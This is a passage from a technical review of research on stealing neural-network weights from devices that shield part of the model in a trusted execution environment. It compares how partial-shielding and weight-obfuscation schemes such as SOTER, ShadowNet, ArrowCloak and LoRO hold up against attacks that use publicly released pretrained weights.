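The copy therefore matches the owner's model exactly in the exposed part. In the hidden part, it differs only by how far the owner's fine-tuning moved the weights from their public values. At the black-box baseline, every entry of $m$ is 1, so the copy contains none of the changes from fine-tuning.

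To correct the remaining error, Zhang and colleagues trained the substitute on the victim's labels. They used the published code of Orekondy and colleagues' attack and kept to the 1% cap on queries.

### Four schemes with different gaps

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems that split a network between a TEE and a GPU. They set five aside, three of them because they cannot prevent model theft, and sorted the other ten into five groups by what the TEE holds. They then attacked one scheme from each group, using the settings from that scheme's paper. Four of the five schemes hide parts of the network that an attacker has to fill in. The fifth, ShadowNet, disguises its exposed weights and withholds none of the large layers.

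| Scheme | What the TEE hides | What the designers wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | Membership inference by the device's owner |
| Serdab | The first four layers | A cloud server seeing users' inputs |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | Theft of the model by the device's owner |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | Theft of the model, and tampering with its answers |

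SOTER also multiplies the exposed layers by secret numbers, which the attacker has to remove first. Magnitude runs the network's non-linear steps in the TEE as well, but those steps contain no weights to steal.

The last column follows the survey by Li and colleagues, which extends the study and shares most of its authors. According to that survey, only the designers of Magnitude and SOTER had tested their schemes against model theft. A successful attack on Serdab therefore contradicts no claim by its designers. The result is still useful because an owner might hide the first layers to protect users' privacy and assume that this also protects the weights.

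### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training photographs in 100 categories. The cap allows just under 500 queries, or about five labels per category. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

DarkneTZ hides the layer that turns 512 numbers into 100 scores. That layer has 51,300 parameters (512 × 100 weights and 100 biases) out of about 11.2 million in ResNet-18, and the attacker copies the other 99.5% exactly. Magnitude hides about 112,000 weights, or 1%, scattered through the network. If Serdab's four layers are the first four convolutions, they hold about 120,000 weights, which is also close to 1%. SOTER's share depends on which layers it randomly selects, because the later layers are much larger than the early ones.

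These are the results after training:

| What the TEE hides | Accuracy | Fidelity | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 81.63% | 95.40% | 100% |
| DarkneTZ's share | 70.11% | 75.72% | 99.68% |
| Serdab's share | 78.01% | 88.49% | no valid figure |
| Magnitude's share | 74.84% | 81.29% | 100% |
| SOTER's share | 79.28% | 86.92% | 100% |
| Everything (black-box) | 15.41% | 15.49% | 25.98% |

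The white-box and black-box accuracies are 66 points apart. The attack on DarkneTZ closed 83% of that gap, and the attack on SOTER closed 96%. None of the four schemes kept the attack's accuracy close to the black-box level, as partial shielding is supposed to do.

The substitute in the white-box row has all of the victim's weights, so it should agree with the victim on every image, but it agreed on only 95.40%. Its accuracy was also higher, at 81.63%, than the 79.94% that Zhang and colleagues list elsewhere for the victim. The two were evidently not the same model. Perhaps the substitute was trained further on the victim's labels, although a white-box attacker has no need to do this. The attack on SOTER fell less than one point short of the 79.94% listed for the victim.

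Serdab has no valid transferability figure because the published column for it repeats its fidelity figures on every network and dataset. For the other three schemes, almost every adversarial example the attacker made on the substitute also fooled the victim. This was true even for DarkneTZ, where the substitute and the victim disagreed on nearly a quarter of ordinary test images. A missing last layer therefore barely hinders an attacker who only wants to fool the device. The examples probably transfer because the substitute shares the victim's own earlier layers, as with Qaiss and colleagues' substitutes.

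### Five networks and four datasets

The 2023 study's main results cover 12 cases, with three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16) each tested on four datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten categories of larger photographs) and UTKFace (faces that the victim models sort into four racial groups). An appendix adds ResNet-34 and VGG19, bringing the total to 20 cases. Li and colleagues left the original 12 cases unchanged and included all 20 in one set of averages.

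Both papers divide each substitute's accuracy by the black-box accuracy for the same network and dataset, then average the ratios. The last column below averages the 20 published accuracies directly.

| What the TEE hides | Ratio to black-box, 12 cases | Ratio to black-box, 20 cases | Mean accuracy, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 | 4.57 | 85.1% |
| DarkneTZ's share | 3.92 | 4.27 | 80.5% |
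| Serdab's share | 4.03 | 4.10 | 77.5% |
| Magnitude's share | 3.91 | 3.85 | 72.1% |
| SOTER's share | 3.76 | 4.20 | 77.7% |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.8% |

A low black-box accuracy inflates the ratios. For VGG19 with nothing hidden, the accuracy is above 90% on both CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, but the ratio is 8.5 on CIFAR-10, where the black-box attacker scored 10.90%, and 1.9 on UTKFace, where it scored 46.44%. The attacker's average accuracy is easier to interpret. It was 72% to 80% against the four schemes, 85% with nothing hidden and 24% with everything hidden.

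The results don't support a ranking of the four schemes. SOTER had the lowest ratio over 12 cases but the second highest, after DarkneTZ, over 20 cases. Of the 80 attacks, 20 on each scheme, 67 closed more than 80% of the gap between the black-box and white-box accuracies.

Transferability varied less than accuracy. Against DarkneTZ it was at least 95% in all 20 cases, compared with 4% to 27% for the black-box baseline. The lowest transferability came from AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where the substitute had only 41.57% accuracy and 52.47% fidelity, so even a poor copy was good enough for preparing adversarial examples. Against SOTER, transferability was above 92% in 19 of the 20 cases.

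Partial shielding did not stop membership inference either. Averaged over the 20 cases, the attacker guessed correctly 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the scheme, compared with 50% at the black-box baseline and 69% with nothing hidden.

### Where the attack failed

In six of the 80 attacks, the substitute closed less than half of the gap.

| Scheme | Network and dataset | Attack | Black-box | Nothing hidden |
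|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 14.31% | 12.07% | 91.05% |
| Magnitude | ResNet-34, UTKFace | 45.87% | 46.16% | 87.65% |
| Magnitude | ResNet-18, UTKFace | 64.99% | 45.41% | 90.78% |
| Serdab | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 30.88% | 12.07% | 91.05% |
| SOTER | AlexNet, STL-10 | 37.60% | 15.26% | 76.55% |
| SOTER | AlexNet, UTKFace | 58.86% | 48.62% | 90.01% |

In the first two cases, the attacker gained almost nothing from 99% of the victim's weights. But Magnitude gave ResNet-34 little protection on CIFAR-100, where the attack reached 74.68%, close to the unshielded 80.85%. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, it reached 89.92%. The first two results therefore probably don't reflect real protection, which should also have held on CIFAR-100, where there are ten times as many categories to learn and a tenth as many labels for each.

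A training failure is a more likely explanation. In the standard release of UTKFace, about 46% of the faces in the four groups are labeled "White", so a model that always answered "White" would score about the same as the failed substitute. A substitute that had learned to tell faces apart would be unlikely to match that score. An attacker could detect this failure by holding back a few labels as a test, then train again with gentler settings. Zhang and colleagues report one accuracy for each case and no spread over repeated runs, so their results don't show how often an attacker would need to retry.

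The SOTER failures may have a different cause. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, and their sizes vary so much that a random fifth of them could be a tiny part of the network or more than half of it. If the draw differed between datasets, that would explain why the attack on the same network reached 76.90% on CIFAR-10. An owner whose draw included the largest layers would have real protection, but the network would run more slowly because those layers would be in the TEE.

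### Whether the black-box baseline is too weak

In the comparison with the black-box baseline, both attackers start from the same public model, so the gap in accuracy measures what the exposed private weights add. If the black-box attacker had started from random weights, the gap would also have included the benefit of pretraining.

The size of the gap still depends on how well the black-box attacker uses the public model and the labels. Several signs suggest that this attacker used them badly.

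On UTKFace, the black-box substitutes scored between 45.41% and 48.62% across the five networks, again close to the score for always answering "White", so they had learned almost nothing. On CIFAR-10, the VGG19 substitute scored 10.90%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing, even though the cap allowed almost 50 labels per category.

The STL-10 figures, 15% to 22%, are the most surprising. The labelled photographs in STL-10 came from ImageNet, and its ten categories include ships, trucks, cats and dogs. A network pretrained on ImageNet can already tell most of these categories apart. An attacker could probably do much better without any queries, by mapping the public model's labels to STL-10's categories (every breed of dog becomes "dog"). Nobody has reported that attack on these victims. If it worked, most of the gap on STL-10 would come from a poor baseline and not from the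 exposed weights.

The training settings may explain both the low baseline and the occasional collapse, though this is conjecture. Zhang and colleagues trained their victim models for 100 epochs in batches of 64 images, with a learning rate (which scales the size of each adjustment) that began at 0.1. They took these settings from the attack code they also used for the substitutes, so the substitutes may have been trained with them too. That rate is high for fine-tuning, and on 500 images 100 epochs would amount to only about 800 adjustments. Large early adjustments could erase much of what the substitute gained from pretraining, and a few hundred labels could not replace it. A substitute that already contains most of the victim would lose less, because its answers mostly agree with the labels from the start and the adjustments stay small.

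The baseline is also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence, TEESlice, they included an attacker who knew the original victim's architecture and trained the matching public model on labels alone. This attack is almost the same as the black-box baseline, and the models supplying the labels were about as accurate as the original victims. Yet its results ranged from about half the baseline to more than double it. The attacker got 42.02% for ResNet-34 on STL-10, against a baseline of 20.77%, and 7.78% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, against 15.41%.

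Hung and Ku (2025) later found in *Knockoff Branch* that an attacker with the public pretrained model does not need to fine-tune all of it. Their attack trains about 0.5% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, for 20 epochs. For ResNet-18, that would be about 56,000 parameters, close to the number in the single layer that DarkneTZ hides. Keeping the rest of the model fixed should suit an attacker with few labels, since training then cannot damage it. It is unclear how well their method would work with only 500 queries.

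The choice of method can make a large difference even without a larger budget. The attack in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) beat an older one by more than 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, with 0.5% as many queries and less than a fifth of the running time. The older attack had to generate its own images, which usually takes millions of queries, so the newer attack probably still used far more than 500. The comparison shows that one weak attack is a poor guide to how much an attacker can learn from labels alone. Oliynyk and colleagues describe their 2025 recommendations for designing and evaluating such attacks as the first of their kind, so in 2023 there was no agreed standard for a strong black-box attacker.

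Zhang and colleagues state the 1% limit but not how many queries each attack used. The README for their code, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Artifact for the paper "No Privacy Left Outside"*, names the script for each attack but doesn't give the number of queries either.

The 2023 tests also included black-box attacks with larger query budgets, from 50 to 30,000, but only for comparison with TEESlice, not with the four partial schemes. With 30,000 labels, a black-box attacker would have more than half as many examples as the owner had for CIFAR-100, and should match the victim model much more closely. The advantage from exposed weights presumably shrinks as the query budget grows, but these tests do not measure how quickly.

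A stronger baseline would mostly shrink the gap rather than reverse it. Suppose a better black-box attacker reached 50% accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The white-box substitute would then be 1.6 times as accurate as the black-box one, instead of 5.3 times as in Zhang and colleagues' results. The attacks on the four schemes would still be 20 to 29 percentage points ahead of the baseline, so the schemes would still not provide the protection expected of partial shielding. On STL-10, however, a good baseline might leave only a negligible gap.

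On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, an attacker facing SOTER got within about two points of the unshielded victim's accuracy, and one facing DarkneTZ got within 12. These gaps do not depend on the baseline, and they are the more useful figures for an owner who wants to know how good a stolen copy could be.

### How much the public weights contribute

The attack uses public weights to fill the gap, but the tests do not show how much that helps. Let $A(h, e)$ be the substitute's accuracy after training, when its hidden part starts from weights $h$ and its exposed part from weights $e$. The tests measure

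$$A(\text{public}, \text{victim}) - A(\text{public}, \text{public})$$

which is the value of the exposed weights. The value of the public weights in the gap would be

$$A(\text{public}, \text{victim}) - A(\text{random}, \text{victim})$$

and the study has no figure for the second term. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy only after training, so it is unclear how good the substitute was before it saw any labels.

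For DarkneTZ, the public weights probably contributed nothing to the hidden part. The last layer of an ImageNet model scores 1,000 ImageNet categories, while the victim's scores the owner's own categories. The two layers differ in shape and function, so the attacker has to start the classifier from scratch. If so, the attack on DarkneTZ is the same kind that Liu and colleagues tried on LeNet-5.

On CIFAR-100, the attack did worse against DarkneTZ than against any of the other three schemes on all five networks, even though DarkneTZ hides fewer of ResNet-18's weights than Magnitude does. On the three datasets with ten categories or fewer, the attack on DarkneTZ had the highest accuracy of the four, or tied for it, in nine of 15 cases. This may be because DarkneTZ hides the classifier, so the attacker has to train a new one. A classifier for 100 categories has ten times as many weights to learn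 as one for ten, and the cap on labels leaves only about five per category. When the hidden part is elsewhere, the attacker has the victim's complete classifier and a rough version of the missing layers from the public model.

This explanation is an inference from the pattern. If it is right, a public model helps least with the last layer of a fine-tuned network, but that layer is also the easiest to relearn once the attacker has enough labels. The DarkneTZ figures on CIFAR-100 would then rise quickly with a larger query budget.

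Public weights probably matter most against Serdab. Random weights were a poor replacement for the first layers of Huang and colleagues' language models, even with 51,000 examples. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' attacker replaced the layers Serdab hides with public ones and reached 78.01% with under 500 labels. Random layers seem unlikely to have done as well. But language models and image networks differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much better public layers are than random ones.

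SEAL, like Magnitude, hides the largest weights. Zuo and colleagues' attacker filled SEAL's gaps with random values, and at the 20% setting the exposed weights added only 5 points out of a possible 19. Against Magnitude, with public values in the gaps, the exposed weights added 59 points out of 66 on CIFAR-100. Part of that difference must come from the amount hidden, since Magnitude hides 1% of the weights and SEAL more than 20%, and part from Zuo and colleagues' much stronger black-box attacker.

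Zhang and colleagues point to the public model as the main difference between their results and earlier ones. They argue that DarkneTZ and Magnitude were found secure because they were tested against naive attackers who had no pretrained model or public data. This is plausible for Magnitude, which was tested against an attack that retrains the model. It fits DarkneTZ less well, because DarkneTZ was tested against membership inference, not theft, and because a public model has no matching last layer. Both comparisons are between separate studies. A direct test would need one more run for each case, with the same exposed weights and labels but random numbers in the hidden layers.

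## Using public weights to undo disguised weights

In the attacks on DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and SOTER, the attacker used public weights to fill the places in the copy where private ones were missing. Other schemes leave no such gaps because they send every large layer to the GPU. They first obfuscate the weights, changing them in a way that only the TEE is meant to be able to reverse. Fine-tuning usually leaves private weights close to the public ones, so the attacker can compare the values on the GPU with the public model, work out which changes were made, and undo them. The finished copy then contains the owner's weights rather than public substitutes.

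### Why the disguises are simple

Let $W$ be a layer's table of weights and $X$ its inputs. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised table $\widetilde{W}$, the GPU returns $X\widetilde{W}$, and the TEE converts this into the true result $XW$. The obvious disguise is to add a table $R$ of random numbers to $W$, so that the GPU returns $XW + XR$ and the TEE subtracts $XR$. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing $XR$ takes as much work as computing $XW$, so the TEE might as well run the layer itself.

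A disguise is therefore useful only if the TEE can remove it with little computation. In BERT-Base, a common language model, many weight tables have 768 rows and 768 columns. Multiplying $X$ by one of these tables takes 589,824 multiplications per row of $X$. If the disguise only multiplied each column of the table by a secret number, the TEE could remove it with 768 divisions per row. Designers have mostly used a few operations that need little computation: multiplying weights by secret numbers (scaling), shuffling columns (permutation), and adding masks with a simple structure. All of them leave some property of the original weights unchanged.

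SOTER's disguise is the simplest. It multiplies each exposed layer by one secret number $\mu$, so in the largest layers of ResNet-18 a single unknown covers more than two million weights. An attacker with the public model can estimate it by comparing the overall size of the two layers:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\lVert \mu W \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{pub}} \rVert}$$

If fine-tuning made the layer's weights 1% larger, the estimate of $\mu$ will be 1% too high, and training on a few labels can correct that. SOTER changes $\mu$ from time to time, but this doesn't protect the layer, because each new version is the same layer at a different scale.

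Zhang and colleagues published separate code for their attack on SOTER. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) treats SOTER as a special case of scaling and undoes the scaling by comparing lengths in much this way. Li and colleagues had already listed SOTER's main limitation as the risk that someone might crack the scaling.

### ShadowNet's reused masks

A convolutional layer applies many small filters to an image, and each filter produces one channel of output. *ShadowNet* (2020) hides the filters by adding a random mask to each one. It then shuffles the masked filters together with the masks and sends them all to the GPU. The GPU needs the masks because the TEE recovers a filter's true output by subtracting the mask's output, which would be slow to compute inside the TEE.

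The designers control the number of masks with a setting called the obfuscation ratio. Zhang and colleagues used the original paper's value of 1.2. At that ratio, a layer with 64 filters becomes a set of 77, 13 of which are masks, so each mask has to cover about five filters.

Because masks are reused, subtraction can cancel them. Suppose the set contains both $w_k + f$ and $f$, where $w_k$ is a filter and $f$ is a mask. Subtracting $f$ from $w_k + f$ gives $w_k$. Subtracting $w_l + f$ from $w_k + f$ gives $w_k - w_l$, also without a mask. Any other pair leaves masks in the result, which then has a high variance because the masks are much larger than the weights. Zhang and colleagues subtracted every pair and kept the results with a variance below 0.01. This takes almost no computation, since a set of 77 has only 2,926 pairs.

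The attacker now has the filters, along with some unwanted differences between filters, but not their order. The order matters because the next layer works correctly only if each channel is in a particular place. Zhang and colleagues gave each recovered filter the position of the nearest filter in the same layer of the public model. More than 95% of the positions were correct. They then trained the copy on the victim's labels, as in their other attacks.

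For example, suppose a layer has three filters of two numbers each, and fine-tuning has changed every number by 0.1.

| Position | Public filter | Private filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.9) |
| 3 | (−0.3, −0.9) | (−0.4, −0.8) |

The TEE adds the mask (50, −70) to all three filters and shuffles the mask in with them. The attacker sees four pairs of numbers that look alike:

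- A: (49.6, −70.8)
- B: (50, −70)
- C: (51.1, −69.9)
- D: (49.6, −69.1)

B is the mask. Subtracting it from the others gives the private filters exactly, and the nearest public filter gives each one's position.

| Exposed pair | After subtracting B | Nearest public filter | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.4, −0.8) | 3 | 0.14 |
| C | (1.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| D | (−0.4, 0.9) | 2 | 0.14 |

The attacker doesn't know in advance that B is the mask, but can try each of the four. Subtracting A, C or D leaves every result at least 0.7 from the nearest public filter. In this example, the attacker can therefore use the comparison to identify both the mask and the order.

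The attack worked almost as well as it would have with no protection. Over the 20 combinations of network and dataset, the substitutes averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% when nothing was hidden. In 18 of the 20 cases, accuracy was within five points of the unshielded result. In 19 cases, at least 99.6% of adversarial examples transferred.

The two exceptions were AlexNet on STL-10, where the attack reached 35.98% compared with 76.55% with nothing hidden, and AlexNet on UTKFace, where it reached 73.93% compared with 90.01%. The attack on SOTER also failed with AlexNet on these two datasets. An unlucky random choice of layers could explain the SOTER failures but not these, because ShadowNet doesn't choose layers at random. Something about training AlexNet on those two datasets may have hurt both attacks.

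It is also unclear whether Zhang and colleagues attacked the complete design. The original ShadowNet also multiplies by secret random numbers, a step their description omits. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' formula, the secret number multiplies the filter but not the mask. The masks would then still cancel, leaving a filter that is correct except for its scale. If the number multiplied both, simple subtraction would no longer remove the mask. Wang, Dong and colleagues included the scaling when they attacked ShadowNet on other models, and still recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

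### Why scaling and shuffling are not enough

A column of weights can be thought of as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the column. Shuffling the columns changes where an arrow sits in the table, and multiplying a column by a positive number changes the arrow's length. Neither operation changes the direction in which it points. The usual way to compare directions is the cosine distance,

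$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 0 for two arrows that point the same way and 1 for two arrows at right angles, whatever their lengths.

Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the weight columns. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.0006 between a private column and the public column it came from, compared with 0.80 for the next nearest public column. In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated columns are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the correct match is easy to identify.

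The ArrowMatch attack first pairs each exposed column with the public column closest to it in direction, which reverses the shuffling. It then rescales each exposed column to the length of its public match, which roughly reverses the scaling. Finally, the attacker trains the copy on labels, within the usual 1% cap, to correct the remaining errors in length.

In the three-filter example, suppose the TEE multiplies the private filter (1.1, 0.1) by 5 and exposes (5.5, 0.5). The exposed filter is about 6 degrees from the public filter (1.0, 0.2) and more than 110 degrees from the other two, so the match is clear. Scaling the exposed filter to the length of the matching public filter gives (1.02, 0.09), which has the private filter's exact direction but is about 8% too short.

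Wang, Dong and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on 12 combinations of model and task. They used the image model ViT-Base on three sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food101), and the language models BERT-Base and GPT2-Base on four text-classification tasks each (MNLI, QQP, SST-2 and QNLI). The twelfth combination was GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on SST-2, where the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. On the three smaller models, the attack recovered at least 99.98% of the positions, and the final column lengths were within 2% of the victim's on average.

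They also ran a naive attack, in which they loaded the disguised weights directly into the copy and trained it from there, without comparing the weights to anything. The table shows accuracies averaged over the 12 combinations.

| Scheme | Main disguise | Naive attack | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | One secret number per layer, with 20% of weights hidden | 35.7% | 88.3% |
| TSQP | Scaling, plus training that moves weights away from the public ones | 35.8% | 87.4% |
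| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | 39.5% | 89.1% |
| Tempo | Scaling and shuffling | 35.5% | 89.0% |
| ShadowNet | Masks, scaling and shuffling | 38.1% | 88.9% |

The average was 90.1% with nothing hidden, and 55.5% at the black-box baseline.

These results help separate the value of the public weights from that of the exposed ones, which the 2023 tests on missing layers did not do. The naive attack, which used the disguised weights alone, did little better than guessing. The attacker got 55.5% with the public weights alone and 87% to 89% with both. The naive attack exaggerates how much the public model is needed, because it didn't try to remove the disguise. An attacker can cancel ShadowNet's masks, for instance, without any public model. But for schemes that rely on shuffling, the public model supplied an order that would otherwise have been hard to find.

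TSQP was designed to remove this kind of reference by penalizing the private model during training for staying similar to the public one. Too strong a penalty makes the private model less accurate. In these tests, TSQP lowered the attack's average accuracy by only one or two points compared with the other schemes. Its best result was on GPT2-Base with MNLI, where the attack reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with about 81% against three of the other schemes.

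ArrowMatch worked just as well when the owner fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the public weights fixed and training a small addition to them. On three models, the attack was 1.66 to 1.70 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.75 times when nothing was hidden.

If the owner trained the model from scratch, ArrowMatch has no public weights to compare it with. Wang, Dong and colleagues accept that the simpler disguises may be good enough in that case.

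### ArrowCloak adds a mask in one direction

To defend against their own attack, Wang, Dong and colleagues designed ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows. For each column $w_i$, the TEE picks secret numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ and exposes

$$\widetilde{w}_i = a_i w_i + b_i v$$

after shuffling the columns. The vector $v$ is also secret, and is a weighted sum of the layer's own columns. All the columns in a layer share the same $v$, which is what makes the scheme cheap. The TEE computes $Xv$ once, subtracts the right multiple of it from each column of the GPU's result, and divides by $a_i$.

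In tests on a desktop computer with Intel SGX, inference with ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast, on average, as with the whole model shielded. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input instead of 23.3. Inference with ArrowCloak took 46% longer than with Slalom, which leaves the weights undisguised.

Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch averaged 60.0% accuracy over the 12 combinations, only 4.5 points above the black-box baseline. The margin was much larger in some cases, with the attack reaching 68.5% on CIFAR-10, where the baseline was 51.9%, and 73.5% with BERT-Base on SST-2, where it was 55.3%. These larger margins suggest that ArrowCloak leaked some information even before anyone had designed an attack for it.

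Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, then broke the scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Every exposed column contains a different multiple of the shared vector $v$, so the columns vary far more in that direction than in any other, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds it. On three models, their estimate of the direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. A weaker mask would be harder to detect this way, but it would also turn the columns less, which would help ArrowMatch.

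Finding the direction requires no public model. The attacker needs one for the next steps:

1. Remove the part that lies along $v$ from every exposed column and every public column. For most BERT-Base columns, this leaves 767 of 768 dimensions for comparing directions.
2. Pair the exposed columns with the public ones, choosing the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity.
3. For each pair, find the values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ that would bring the public column closest to the exposed one.
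4. Use those values to reverse the disguise: $\hat{w}_i = (\widetilde{w}_i - \hat{b}_i \hat{v}) / \hat{a}_i$.

The last step starts from the exposed column, so the copy keeps most of the changes from the owner's fine-tuning. Using the matching public column instead would lose those changes.

On six combinations of model and task, ArrowRevelio recovered 99.92% to 100% of the positions. The three copied classifiers agreed with their victims on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed from the victims' by at most 1.6 percentage points. For a model that outlines growths in medical images, the copy's output matched the victim's 98.35% of the time. The other two models were image generators. In six sample pictures from the one that draws emoji, the copy kept the victim's main subject but differed in some details.

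The attack used no labels or queries, so limiting queries does not protect against it. It took about 12 seconds for BERT-Base. In the main tests, the attacker has the exact public model from which the victim model was fine-tuned.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights ArrowCloak disguises is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which some modern cryptography relies. Solving LWE means finding the solution to a set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. They rewrote the recovery of the weights as an LWE problem, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues point out that the proof must go in the other direction. It would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. The rewriting also rounds the numbers inconsistently, and ArrowCloak's tables are not random and independent, as LWE requires, because they all derive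 from the same weights.

### More mask directions cost more time

One way to strengthen ArrowCloak is to use several secret vectors in each layer instead of one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tested this on BERT-Base with SST-2. The last column below shows the extra arithmetic operations for the TEE as a share of those needed to run all the protected layers in the TEE.

| Secret vectors per layer | Positions recovered | Agreement with the victim | Extra TEE work |
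|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

SST-2 has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is about as good as guessing. The owner can therefore stop this attack by using 512 vectors, but the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would doing the whole calculation itself. With 256 vectors, the TEE does half that arithmetic, and the copy still agrees with the victim about three-quarters of the time.

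Even with 512 vectors, the attacker could still put nearly every column in its right place. However, the attacker could not recover the part of each column that lies within the space spanned by the masks, because the private weights and the masks are mixed there and the public model is too imprecise to separate them.

### LoRO and the problem of changing the mask

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also attacks the earlier disguises before proposing its own. Its attack, called model stealing with prior, uses a different method for each kind of disguise. To undo shuffling, the attacker matches exposed and public vectors by similarity. To undo scaling by a factor $s$, the attacker estimates $s$ as the square root of the ratio of exposed to public variance, since multiplying weights by $s$ multiplies their variance by $s^2$. When a mask covers only some of the weights, the attacker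 fine-tunes only those.

This last method would be no help if every weight had a mask, and LoRO therefore masks them all. It exposes

$$\widetilde{W} = W + AB^\top$$

where $A$ and $B$ are tall, narrow tables with $r$ columns each. The product $AB^\top$ is as large as $W$, but the TEE never has to use it directly. It can compute $XA$ first and then multiply the result by $B^\top$. For a 768-by-768 table with $r = 8$, to take an example, this needs 12,288 multiplications per row of $X$ instead of 589,824. LoRO also builds the masks for all its layers from a few shared tables, which reduces the secure memory it needs from gigabytes to tens of megabytes.

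Xiong and colleagues found that an attacker facing LoRO got 0.94 times the black-box accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. LoRO's latency was 1.49 times the baseline, compared with 112 times when the TEE ran everything. The 3.37 is not comparable with the ratios for ArrowMatch, because the black-box baseline there averaged above 55% accuracy, and even a perfect copy could not have doubled it.

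As with SEAL, a result below the black-box baseline means that this particular attack used the exposed weights badly, and the weights may still be useful.

Zhou and colleagues later found a way to use the public weights. Their attack, Collapse, works because a mask of this type alters a column only within a space of $r$ dimensions. With $r = 8$, the other 760 dimensions of each column still line up with the public model, so the attacker only has to work out which dimensions the mask affects.

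An attacker who watches the device for long enough gets help with this, because most designs have the TEE change its secrets every so often. The intention is to stop an attacker from collecting much information about any one disguise. But each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Suppose the attacker records

$$\widetilde{W}_1 = W + A_1 B_1^\top \quad \text{and} \quad \widetilde{W}_2 = W + A_2 B_2^\top$$

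Subtracting one from the other removes $W$ and leaves only the masks, which reveals the dimensions they affect.

Collapse also works on combinations of disguises. The attacker first puts the columns of the different views into the same order, then combines the views to find the shared mask and any weights that have their own masks. The attacker uses the result as the starting point for a copy and fine-tunes it on a small number of labels to remove what remains of the disguise. Zhou and colleagues showed that most published schemes are built from permutation, scaling, masks on scattered weights and masks like LoRO's. They used the attack to make faithful copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO.

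*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found that reusing secrets can be dangerous even without a public model, in schemes that reuse precomputed noise. ShadowNet reuses masks across filters, ArrowCloak reuses a vector across columns, and LoRO reuses tables across layers. The designers of all three did this to spare the TEE from storing or computing a fresh secret for every weight.

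### Mixing columns together

Comparing single columns with the public model no longer works if every column of the disguised table combines several private columns. *GroupCover* (2024) combines them by sorting the columns into groups, mixing the columns in each group using a secret table, and then shuffling them. The work behind *GroupCover* had found that the random changes in earlier schemes are too limited to stop an attacker from stealing the model, a weakness the paper calls the fragility of randomness.

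The TEE has to unmix each group, which takes more work than rescaling or reordering. With $k$ groups, Wang, Dong and colleagues estimated that unmixing takes about $1/k$ of the computation of the full multiplication. They considered this too slow for a lightweight scheme and left GroupCover out of their tests, so ArrowMatch's results don't show whether GroupCover is secure. The GroupCover paper reports a measured overhead of 19% compared with an unprotected model, and security close to the black-box baseline. The two assessments of its overhead are hard to reconcile without a test on the same models and hardware.

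More recent designs address different weaknesses in the earlier ones. *Amulet* (2025) responds to Zhang and colleagues' variance test, which had shown that the statistical distribution of ShadowNet's disguised weights leaks information. It combines a TEE with a new disguise meant to cover the whole model. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) more directly targets the comparison with public weights. It permutes and scales the private filters and adds decoys to them, so that they no longer resemble their public originals. ArrowMatch suggests that permutation and scaling would give little protection against an attacker who has the public model, so most of the protection would have to come from the decoys.

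Earlier schemes with strong guarantees are slow because they send data back to the TEE so often. *SLIM* (ICML 2026) addresses this by passing the disguised values through several disguised layers in a row before the TEE has to handle them again. This gives the attacker fewer exchanges to observe, but it would not stop attacks such as ArrowRevelio, which need only the exposed weights. SLIM's protection against an attacker with the public model would have to come from how it transforms the weights.

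Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise, which keeps the existing operations but also mixes a few columns at a time and changes the rows as well as the columns. In tests on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two small Qwen2.5 language models, it reduced the accuracy of copies made with Collapse to the black-box level on average. They did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise for these tests, and they do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak had passed the same kind of test against ArrowMatch, but about a year later Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it with an attack designed for it.

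## Hiding more of the model, or exposing only public weights

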